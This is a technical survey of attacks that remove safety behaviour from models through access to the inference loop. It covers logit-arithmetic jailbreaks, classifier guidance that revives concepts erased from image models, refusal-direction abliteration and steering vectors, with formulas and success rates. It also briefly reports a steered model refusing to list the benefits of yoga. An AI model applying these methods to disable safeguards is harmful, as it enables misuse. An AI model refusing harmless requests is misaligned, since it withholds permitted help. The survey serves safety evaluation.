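Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, ask whether multiplying by this ratio is the best way to combine the three models. They treat a language model as a forecaster of $Y_{\text{pre}}$, the next token that the model would have produced before safety training. A safety-trained model forecasts $Y_{\text{pre}}$ badly for harmful requests because it gives too much probability to refusals. They offer this as a convenient way to model safety training, without claiming that it really works this way.

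The mathematics rests on two assumptions. First, the helper is calibrated, so when it gives a token a 30 percent probability, that token is the pre-alignment one 30 percent of the time. Second, for each forecast the helper makes, the predictor gives the target's average forecast across the contexts where the helper makes that forecast. Real small models satisfy neither assumption exactly.

Let the loss $\ell$ be minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to $Y_{\text{pre}}$. Under the two assumptions, the combination improves on the target by at least

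$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(p_{\text{target}}, Y_{\text{pre}}) - \ell(p^*, Y_{\text{pre}})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{helper}} \,\|\, p_{\text{predictor}})\big]$$

The paper's main theorem gives the two losses in the opposite order, but the proof establishes this version. The more the two small models disagree, the larger the guaranteed improvement. In the three-token example, the KL divergence is about 1.8 bits. Across all contexts where the small models gave those forecasts, the combination would on average multiply the probability of the pre-alignment token by at least 3.5.

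Without further information, no other rule can guarantee a better result than multiplication for this loss. If the small models are only roughly right, the guarantee shrinks by an error term and can disappear. The theorem is also about next-token forecasts, and a better forecast of the pre-alignment text is not necessarily a correct or useful answer.

Other losses lead to other rules, for example squared error leads to addition, $p_{\text{target}} + p_{\text{helper}} - p_{\text{predictor}}$, with an adjustment if any result is negative. In the example, this gives 20 percent for refusal and 78 percent for compliance, almost the same as multiplication. The rules differ more for rare tokens. If the helper gives a token 1 percent and the predictor gives it 0.001 percent, multiplication raises the token's probability a thousandfold before normalising, even if the difference is mostly noise, while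 addition raises it by about one percentage point.

Lu and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that multiplies when the helper gives a token less probability than the predictor and otherwise adds a scaled difference. In the example, the hybrid would reduce refusal to 11 percent. They prove that it is optimal only when there are two possible tokens, so the case for using it on real vocabularies is empirical.

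They tested the rules on 200 harmful requests from each of two sets, using published small models as helpers. On Llama 3.3 70B, the hybrid did about as well as the best alternatives. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which has stronger safety training, it reached the helper's own success rate, while every other rule stayed below 30 percent. The large model's refusals therefore no longer lowered the hybrid's success rate on GPT-OSS, but the large model may not have added anything, because an attacker could have had the same success rate by running the 20-billion-parameter helper alone.

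### The jailbreak tax

An attack can get past a refusal and still produce a worse answer than the model could have given. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measure this loss with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics or biology questions, attacked those models, and marked the answers. If $U_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse, and $U_{\text{jail}}$ its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack, then

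$$\text{JTax} = \frac{U_{\text{base}} - U_{\text{jail}}}{U_{\text{base}}}$$

A tax of zero means that the attack preserved the model's full ability. The tax varied widely across eight kinds of attack, most of which work through the prompt. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92 percent, while fine-tuning the model to stop refusing reduced it little. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes, and the tax was not lower for larger models.

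The team also tested real safety training by rewording mathematics problems to sound dangerous. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99 percent of them, but its accuracy fell by up to 26 percent. GPT-OSS similarly lost accuracy when attackers made it skip its reasoning.

Lu and colleagues measured the tax of logit arithmetic on a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to refuse mathematics. Their helper was the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama, and their predictor was a copy of that helper trained to refuse mathematics. On school problems, the hybrid rule got 99 percent of questions answered with a tax of zero. They did not measure the tax on Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-OSS 120B, which they tested with harmful requests. It could be higher on those two models, because a developer's full safety training changes a model much more broadly than training it to refuse mathematics.

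On harder problems, the measured tax was often negative, as low as −41 percent, more likely because of selection than because the attack made the model better at mathematics. As the paper explains, long solutions often hit the length limit, so the hardest questions dropped out of the calculation. With multiplication, the model answered 84 percent of the hardest set and got 26 percent of the set right, which is 31 percent of the questions it answered. The formula compares that 31 percent with the original model's 22 percent on all questions. Comparing 26 with 22 percent is fairer, and with 300 questions a gap of that size could easily be chance.

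### Does control of the logits amount to fine-tuning?

If a fine-tuned model gives next-token probabilities $q$ and the original gives $p$, adding $\log q - \log p$ to the original's logits reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. But an attacker who could compute $q$ would already have the fine-tuned model. In practice, the attacker replaces the correction from fine-tuning the large model, $\Delta_{\text{large}}$, with the correction from fine-tuning a small one, $\Delta_{\text{small}}$. The resulting logits are off by $\Delta_{\text{large}} - \Delta_{\text{small}}$.

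For refusals, this error seems to be small, probably because large and small models need a similar shift away from the opening words of a refusal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 directly on harmful examples, fine-tuning succeeded on 93.7 percent of requests, compared with 99.4 percent for the logit attack, and harm scores were similar. The small loss of performance in mathematics also suggests that the error is small. A provider that withholds fine-tuning because customers could use it to remove refusals should therefore be just as wary of offering full control of the logits.

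Combining logits works much less well for skills that the large model would have to learn. When Liu, Han and colleagues used a small programming model to correct the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, they closed only about 30 percent of the gap between Llama 2 and a large model trained on code. On most of their programming tests, the combination did worse than the small programming model alone.

The success of logit arithmetic also depends on the helper model. Against Llama 2 70B, Zhao and colleagues' success rate fell from 99 to 74 percent when they used a helper with 1.3 billion parameters, and to 36 percent when they used a base model not trained to answer harmful requests. Making a good helper still requires fine-tuning, though the model can be a tenth of the target's size. Attackers can avoid fine-tuning by downloading a helper, as Lu and colleagues did.

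The basic rule also requires all three models to share a vocabulary, because it adds their scores token by token. This used to restrict attackers mostly to helper models from the target's own family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes how to avoid this restriction by converting each model's predictions into predictions about the next byte of text. With this method, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models could proxy-tune Llama 3.1 8B despite its different vocabulary, so developers can't rely on an unusual vocabulary for protection.

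Logit arithmetic can use only what is already in the models it combines, whereas fine-tuning can teach a model new facts from its training data. If the target, helper and predictor each assign a 25 percent probability to each of four possible answers, the combination does too. But a model can have partial knowledge that doesn't show in its top answer. Suppose the target assigns 40 percent to the right answer and 60 percent to a wrong one, the helper assigns 30 and 70, and the predictor assigns 15 and 85. The combination then assigns 62 percent to the right answer, even though the wrong answer is the top answer of both the target and the helper. Testing each model separately therefore can't rule out that the combination will do better.

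Finally, the attacker may see only some of the probabilities. A customer who can read probabilities but not edit logits can still run the attack by choosing each token on their own machine and sending the text so far back to the model to continue. This requires access to both token probabilities and prefill. Liu, Sap and colleagues had both for a small GPT-3 model. Although the API returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, they cut the share of prompts that led to toxic text from 52 to 11 percent. The later GPT-3.5 API returned probabilities for only five tokens and did not let customers continue a partial answer, so proxy-tuning worked only for one-token answers.

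Returning only a short list of likely tokens offers little protection if the list includes tokens that begin a compliant answer. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, safe and unsafe models shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens even at the start of an answer. Hiding all the probabilities offers more protection. Wu and colleagues expect logit attacks to be less effective against services that do this, although attackers can sometimes recover the hidden probabilities through many queries.

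### Elicited or supplied capability

When a combination of models gives a dangerous answer, the ability may have come from the attacked model or from the attacker's helper model. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which, because if the helper could have done the task alone, withholding the attacked model would not have prevented the harm.

An evaluator can find out by scoring the helper alone, the target alone and the combination on the same set of questions with checkable answers. The helper's score is the right baseline partly because, if the target were no better than the predictor, $p_{\text{target}}$ and $p_{\text{predictor}}$ would cancel and the rule would return exactly the helper's probabilities. Any reliable improvement on the helper therefore depends on something that the target has and the predictor lacks.

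The target's score needs more care, because a model that refuses to answer scores close to zero regardless of its ability. The tester should use a version without refusal training where one exists, or otherwise remove the refusals by fine-tuning. In this table, the mathematics results come from Lu and colleagues' hybrid rule, with the target's score taken from the version without refusal training. The other two rows come from Liu, Han and colleagues.

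| Task and target | Helper alone | Target alone | Combination | Likely source of the ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | about 89% | 88% | Unclear |
| Competition mathematics, middle level, same model | 37% | 52% | 55% | Mostly elicited |
| Competition mathematics, hardest level, same model | 10% | 22% | 19% | Mostly elicited |
| Python programming, Llama 2 13B | 69% | 34% | 66% | Supplied |
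| Questions about recent news, GPT-3.5 | 37% | 54% | 57% | Mostly the target's, with a small supplied gain |

The school problems are too easy to show a clear difference between the models, since a three-point gap on 300 questions could be chance. The harder problems give much better evidence, because the combination performs near the large model's level and well above the helper's. In the news test, the helper had trained on articles retrieved for the test questions, and most of the events happened after GPT-3.5's training data ended. So the gain of about two points probably came from the helper, even though it did much worse than GPT-3.5 overall.

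Average accuracy can hide differences between questions, so a tester should also count the questions that the combination gets right and the helper gets wrong. The helper should have as many tries as the combination, because extra tries alone could produce some of those successes. Attack success rates are a poor substitute for accuracy in this test. Zhao and colleagues report a rate of 96.5 percent for the helper, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

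## Steering generation with an external classifier

Logit arithmetic requires a second model that can generate text, but an attacker can also steer generation with a classifier, which only scores what another model produces. For example, a classifier can estimate how likely each unfinished picture is to show a church, and the attacker can use those scores to steer an image model towards churches. The best evidence on what such guidance can recover comes from image models, because developers have tried to remove unwanted subjects from their weights and researchers have tried to bring those subjects back.

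### Guidance from Bayes' rule

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that an image model produces picture $x$, and $p(c \mid x)$ the classifier's probability that $x$ shows concept $c$. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the model's pictures that show $c$:

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x)\, p(c \mid x)}{p(c)}$$

A diffusion model can't list every possible picture and reweight them all. But it works in small steps, and each step needs only the direction in which the picture becomes more probable. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x$ removes $p(c)$, which doesn't depend on $x$:

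$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)$$

The model already supplies the first term. At step $t$, the unfinished picture is a mixture of a clean picture and noise, $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$, and the network's noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ is approximately $-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \nabla \log p(x_t)$. To add the second term, the loop replaces the noise estimate with

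$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - s\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\; \nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

where $s$ is the strength of the guidance. The gradient comes from the classifier alone, so the attacker needs to change the picture between steps but doesn't need a backward pass through the image model.

With a guidance strength $s$ above 1, the loop samples roughly from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^s$. Suppose a developer's edits have left a concept in one of every million pictures the model generates, and the classifier assigns the concept a probability of 99 percent for pictures that show it and 1 percent for all others. Ideal guidance would raise the concept's share to about 0.01 percent at $s = 1$, 1 percent at $s = 2$ and 49 percent at $s = 3$. Guidance would not produce the concept at any strength if the model gave such pictures a probability of exactly zero.

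Most image generators don't use a separate classifier. They use classifier-free guidance, which *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes as the most popular method. The model estimates the noise twice, with the text prompt and without it ($\varnothing$), and the loop exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

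By Bayes' rule, this difference replaces the classifier's gradient, so the model guides itself. An edit to the weights can therefore disrupt this built-in guidance while leaving the model able to generate the subject. An attacker can then supply external guidance.

### Why text needs a different method

A loop can make a pixel slightly darker, but it can't move a token slightly from "cat" towards "dog". Text guidance therefore usually applies Bayes' rule to whole candidates. For the next token $v$,

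$$p(v \mid y_{<t}, c) \propto p(v \mid y_{<t})\; p(c \mid y_{<t}, v)$$

FUDGE, a method from 2021, trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have a wanted property. During generation, it reweights the most likely next tokens by adding the classifier's log-probability for each one to its logit, so it requires the same access as logit arithmetic.

Value-guided search works with longer pieces of text. The loop samples several continuations, scores each unfinished answer with a value model, and extends only the best. Suppose an answer has ten parts and the model gets each right half the time. A whole answer is then right once in 1,024 tries. If the value model recognises a correct part as soon as it appears, the loop needs about two tries per part, which is as much text as two whole answers. The value model supplies the ten bits of selection, but it has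 to judge unfinished answers well.

Attackers can still use gradients to change the model's activations, which are continuous. PPLM, an earlier method, runs a classifier on the activations, shifts them to raise the classifier's score, and recomputes the next-token probabilities. Attackers can also use gradients to search for a better prompt or to optimise a vector that replaces a word.

### Avoidance and destruction

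Image models can produce explicit, private or copyrighted pictures. Retraining a large model without the offending data is expensive, so developers usually edit the trained model instead, a method called concept erasure. If the edited model responds to a prompt for a church with some other pleasant picture, that doesn't show it can no longer draw churches, because a model also produces a pleasant picture when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters.

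*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit could erase a concept. In avoidance, the edit interferes with the model's internal guidance, so the prompt no longer leads to the concept. In destruction, the edit lowers the probability $p(x)$ of images of the concept, whatever the prompt. Guidance from an external classifier should recover the concept after avoidance but mostly fail after destruction.

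The tests covered seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open-weight model, with ten objects and three artistic styles. UCE and ESD-x edit only the layers through which the prompt influences the picture. UCE calculates its edit directly, while ESD-x trains the model with guidance reversed. ESD-u applies the same training to the main image network. RECE repeatedly removes text vectors that could still revive the concept. Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to make them more likely, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains the model against them.

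The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an automatic classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column covers unrelated concepts, where a high figure is good.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Completion from step 5 | Completion from step 10 | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
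| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to work with ordinary prompts, but their results differ sharply under textual inversion, an attack that learns a new text vector from pictures of the concept. Textual inversion revived the concept in 58 percent of pictures from RECE, while UnlearnDiffAtk, another attack on the text input, revived it in only 7 percent. A developer who had run only UnlearnDiffAtk would have thought RECE robust.

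In the completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finishes the picture, much as a language model continues a prefill. STEREO resisted after 5 steps but not after 10. The test makes little sense as an attack, since anyone with the original model could use it for all 50 steps, but it is more useful as a warning about editing features that let customers upload a picture for the model to rework.

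The noise test changes only the sampler, adding extra random noise after each step. Much of its effect comes simply from using a random sampler. The usual deterministic sampler produced the concept in close to 0 percent of pictures. Two ordinary random samplers produced it in 17 to 18 percent of UCE's pictures and about 21 percent of ESD-x's, and the extra noise raised these figures to 22 and 31 percent. Lu and colleagues also kept the best picture from several runs, which probably accounts for part of the increase. They sketch a proof that noise gives a positive chance of recovering the concept, but it assumes that the model retains traces of the concept, which is the point in question.

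Another test hides part of a picture and has the model fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 62 to 69 percent of the results for every method, but it scored the whole picture, including the part that was never hidden, so a similarity score for the filled region is more informative. That score was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector and 22.7 for STEREO. The model edited with Task Vector, which had resisted textual inversion, could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

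Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one nearby alternative, which would be expected if the prompt still pointed towards the concept but the model could no longer generate it. The two ESD methods produced more varied images. This supports the distinction between destruction and avoidance, though they acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent replacement too.

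### What an outside classifier recovered

In the published version of the study, Lu and colleagues add a direct test of guidance. They trained a small classifier to recognise the concept in the model's compressed, noisy versions of pictures, then used its gradient to steer every step. They report that this revealed traces of concepts even in models that had resisted other tests.

The available percentages are second-hand. They come from Papernotes' *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a machine-written summary whose figures for the other tests match the preprint:

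| Erasure method | Classifier guidance | Guidance with extra noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task Vector | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7% | 4.1% |

If these figures are right, guidance with noise brought UCE almost back to the unedited model's 78 percent. Task Vector is more instructive, because guidance recovered the concept about five times as often as textual inversion did. An edit can withstand a search for prompts and still fail against someone who controls the denoising steps. The summary mentions a search over 24 guidance strengths, so a single try would presumably succeed less often.

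Gradient ascent resisted almost every attack, but it also damaged the model most. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52 percent of its pictures, compared with 75 percent for UCE. STEREO did nearly as much damage. Developers therefore have to choose between fairly thorough erasure and a model that still draws everything else well, because none of these seven methods offered both.

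### Finding the right starting noise

Whoever runs the loop also chooses the noise that a picture starts from. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) took pictures of concepts that had been erased from a model and ran the diffusion process backwards to find starting noise (a seed) that would reproduce each picture. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Every erased model could reproduce the pictures with good fidelity. They also found at least ten well-separated seeds for each picture in a smaller set.

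A seed could simply have the picture hidden in it, so the researchers checked whether the seeds were plausible as random noise. For a seed $z$ with $d = 16{,}384$ numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{\lVert z \rVert^2}{2}$$

They measured how far this value lay from that of true random noise, then divided the distance for pictures of erased concepts by the distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio near 1 means that the pictures of erased concepts are no harder to reach than the photographs. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many ratios were close to the unedited model's.

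This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The formula depends only on the seed's length, so a seed that contains a picture's structure can pass if its length is normal. The seeds also count as likely only when compared with those of photographs. In one example the paper plots, both groups averaged more than ten standard deviations from random noise, so someone drawing seeds at random would practically never find one. Finally, the method starts from the picture it recovers.

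Rusanovsky and colleagues address the concern that inversion is too powerful a test. When they shuffled small patches of a church picture, the model reproduced the result badly and from a less likely seed, so inversion can't reproduce every image equally well. Their results are good evidence that erased models can still represent the pictures, but they don't show that an attacker who lacks a picture could obtain it.

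*M-ErasureBench* (2026) measures whether an erased concept returns, rather than whether a specific image does. Inverted seeds brought the concept back more than half the time in nearly every category when the attacker had full access to the erased model and the prompt was empty or just the word "image".

### Reversing an erasure by fine-tuning

For comparison, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, changed the weights instead of the inference loop. Across ten objects, a classifier recognised the object in 75 percent of the original model's pictures and 0.5 percent after erasure with ESD. About 200 training steps with ESD's objective reversed brought the figure back to 77 percent. For UCE, the figure rose from 11 to 49 percent. They timed the process for one object at just over six minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

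They conclude that the concepts had been dormant. The speed of recovery supports that, but fine-tuning can also teach a model new concepts. Their second method, DreamBooth, trains on example pictures. For Rembrandt's style, it raised a similarity score to 0.87. The original model had scored 0.19 before any erasure, so recovery alone can't explain the result.

Later work has started to address these weaknesses. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) observes that most erasure research has paid little attention to whether erasure survives later fine-tuning. *VisualErase* (2026) argues that redirecting a prompt doesn't necessarily remove the underlying ability, and trains against the visual path to the concept, including generation without a prompt. *CGCE* (2025) instead uses a classifier defensively, to detect and adjust unsafe prompts while the model runs. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it can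 protect a hosted service but not a downloaded model.

### The limits of a guide

Following a classifier's gradient raises the classifier's score, but it may do so by adding a texture or a faint pattern instead of the object. If the tester then scores the pictures with the same classifier, these failures count as successes. A separate classifier or a person should score the pictures.

Ordinary classifiers also have trouble with unfinished pictures. Väth and colleagues, in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-Robust Classifiers*, found that classifiers not built to withstand noise lost much of their accuracy on noisy inputs, and their gradients became unstable. Their remedy is to show the classifier an estimate of the finished picture,

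$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\; \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

and to smooth the gradients over successive steps. This widens the choice of guides to include classifiers trained only on clean pictures. But an exact gradient now has to run back through the image model, so it requires more access and computation.

Raising the strength also makes the results less varied. At $s = 10$, guidance favors a picture that the classifier rates at 99 percent over one that it rates at 90 percent by a factor of 2.6, even if both clearly show a church. Eventually the classifier's quirks affect the results more than what the model has learned about how pictures should look.

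The guide may also supply the knowledge that the attacker seems to have recovered, so here too it is unclear whether the capability was elicited or supplied. A label such as "church" carries little information, but the gradient is a long list of numbers at every step and could carry much more. The low success rate on the gradient-ascent model in Lu and colleagues' test suggests that the guide couldn't draw the concepts by itself. That model is an imperfect control, because it also drew unrelated things badly. A better control would apply the same guide to an undamaged model that had never seen the concept.

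Judging whether a picture shows a church is much easier than drawing one, but the gap can be smaller for hard technical problems. A classifier that reliably distinguishes a working design from a plausible failure already contains much of the required expertise, and the generator mainly supplies candidates.

### Biological sequence models

This matters most for models that generate biological sequences. They continue a sequence instead of answering a request, so refusal training has no direct counterpart for them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that alignment methods for general-purpose models transfer poorly to biological ones. Some developers have instead left hazardous data out of the training set.

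Researchers have tested such data exclusions mainly by fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which further training partly restored an excluded ability, though performance was modest. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) gives a framework for such tests and concludes that current data exclusion has limits as a safeguard.

Neither result measures what an external guide could do, and the image experiments don't show this either, because those models had learned the concept before anyone tried to erase it. A model trained on filtered data may never have learned the hazardous material. If the filtering worked, a guide would have to supply most of the missing information. The risk would then depend heavily on who has access to accurate predictors of harmful properties, and a developer who assessed only the generator would miss it.

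## Reading and changing activations

Whoever runs the inference loop can guide a model with a classifier that scores its outputs. They can also read and change the activations that pass from layer to layer inside the model.

Reading a model's activations doesn't change its answer. Providers use activation probes to catch misuse. An attacker can read activations to see how close a model is to refusing, which the text of a refusal doesn't show. Activations can also reveal what a developer trained the model on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject.

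Changing a model's activations alters the input to later layers, and therefore the model's output. Most attacks that do this start with reading activations, which the attacker uses to choose the change. An attacker who can change but not read the activations of a hosted open-weight model can do this reading on their own copy.

### Adding a direction and removing one

Let $h$ be the activation at some layer and token, and $v$ a vector of the same length. Steering adds a multiple of $v$:

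$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the effect. Removing a direction instead subtracts the projection of $h$ onto it:

$$h' = h - (\hat v^\top h)\,\hat v, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

For an activation $h = (3, 4)$ and a direction $v = (1, 0)$, steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5, 4)$ and removing the direction gives $(0, 4)$. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas the amount removed depends on how much of the direction was present in that activation.

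The usual way to find a steering vector is to run the model on two sets of prompts, $A$ and $B$, that differ in one respect, and subtract the average activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Computing a steering vector from contrasting prompts requires no gradients or training, and a few dozen prompts of each kind can be enough. Developers use these vectors to adjust a model's tone, format or honesty without retraining it.

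### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to refusals. They subtracted a model's average activations on 128 harmless instructions from its average activations on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. Each subtraction gave a candidate vector, and they chose the one that best controlled refusal on another set of prompts while changing little else.

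"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each model's activations that controls refusal. Removing this direction at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The paper scored responses by searching for refusal phrases and by using a classifier to detect harmful content.

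Removing a direction doesn't require a modified loop. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. If $W$ is a matrix that writes to that stream and $x$ is its input, then

$$(I - \hat v \hat v^\top)\,(Wx) = (W - \hat v \hat v^\top W)\,x$$

Editing every such matrix once in the weight file therefore has the same effect as removing the direction at every step, so a model vulnerable to one attack is also vulnerable to the other. Others have used this weight edit, called abliteration, against models built to withstand fine-tuning.

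With the edited weights, attack success on 159 harmful requests was 75 to 84 percent for three Qwen models, with or without a system prompt. For three Llama 2 models, it was 4 to 23 percent with the default system prompt and 61 to 80 percent without it. The higher range is the relevant one for adversaries who run their own loop, because they can leave out the system prompt.

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues later found whole families of directions, rather than just one, that can each control refusal. Another team found separate directions for refusal and harmfulness, which fits what Yang and colleagues saw during prefill attacks.

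*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of questions that lack information or ask for something the model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of the 11 directions made models refuse more, on both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

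Removal separated the directions better. Removing the safety direction ended most refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests they should have declined in the other categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals much more broadly. This complexity does little to hinder an attacker who wants harmful answers, because the safety direction is the one they need. It matters more to a defender, who might protect or monitor one direction and miss others.

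Researchers still use the 2024 recipe. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) applies both formulas to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. It also uses the direction to read activations, by measuring how closely those on each question align with it.

### Steering that was meant to be harmless

A developer who steers a model for an ordinary reason may accidentally weaken its refusals. In *Steering Externalities* (February 2026), Xiong, He and colleagues studied this case, in which the developer controls the steering and the attacker can only enter text.

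They made two vectors from harmless data. The first, meant to stop needless refusals, came from 100 ordinary instructions paired with compliant and refusing openings. It cut Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 percent. The second, meant to make the model answer in JSON, a common data format, raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON from 61 to 74 percent.

Both vectors also weakened safety on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests with its own trained classifier for grading. Without attack prompts, the compliance vector raised attack success on Llama 3 8B from 2 to 38.5 percent. The JSON vector raised it on Llama 2 7B from 0 to 11.5 percent. The first result isn't very surprising, since the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON result is more worrying because nothing about the vector's purpose suggests a safety problem, though grammar constraints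 have a similar effect.

Steering also made prompt attacks more effective. An automated attack that succeeded on 77 percent of requests against Llama 2 7B reached 95 percent with the compliance vector and 89 percent with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also improved, but they were tested on only 50 requests, so a rise from 10 to 14 percent means two more successes.

One possible reason steering and prompt attacks work better together is that their effects on refusal add up. Suppose the model refuses whenever a score $w^\top h$, computed from its activations $h$, is above a threshold. Adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the score by $\alpha\, w^\top v$. If a harmful request scores 5 and the threshold is 3, steering that subtracts 1 leaves the refusal in place, and so does a prompt attack that subtracts 1.5. Together they bring the score to 2.5, and the model complies.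 Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most over the first few tokens, where refusal training is concentrated. They also found that about 60 percent of harmful requests moved to the harmless side of a two-dimensional map of the activations, but this evidence is weaker because such maps distort distances.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested a wider range of vectors in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026). They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. GPT-4o-mini graded the models' answers to 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests. In the most striking case, steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised the attack success rate from 4 to 42 percent, and adding a simple prompt attack raised it to 80 percent.

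The 42 percent is an extreme case. Without attack prompts, most vectors changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points, and the average change for that model across all vectors and strengths was 3.3 points. The average change was 21 points with a prompt attack that told the model to begin its answer with a set phrase. Some vectors made the model safer, including one for coordinating with other AI systems, so a vector's name is a poor guide to its side effects. *SteeringSafety*, a framework for testing these effects, likewise found that they depend on the combination of steering method, model and aspect of safety.

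An attacker can also cause the effect deliberately. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attacker who contributes poisoned data to a shared dataset from which others compute their vectors. The data appear to be about something like bullet points, but the resulting vector also points away from refusal. The victim runs the attack on their own machine, as with an altered chat template.

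### Random vectors

Even a random steering vector can make a model comply with harmful requests. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the middle layers of several open-weight models and tested them on the same 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The unsteered models refused every request. Random steering raised compliance to between 1 and 13 percent, depending on the model and the request. Qwen3-8B judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. Human checkers agreed with 94 percent of its judgments that an answer was harmful.

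For Llama 3.1 8B the average was 4.6 percent, at a strength that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. That amounts to 4.4 bits of selection. The model always picked its most likely token, so the random vector provided the variety that normally comes from repeated sampling. The figure varied widely by topic, from 13 percent for fraud to 0.1 percent for sexual content.

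The team also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate directions, each of which often matches a recognisable concept. Steering with these features worked about as well as steering with random vectors, or slightly better. Of 1,000 features, 668 broke at least five of the 100 requests, and the most effective ones represented harmless concepts such as "brand identity". But no feature broke half of the requests, and success on one request was a poor predictor of success on another. A developer therefore can't make a short list of dangerous features.

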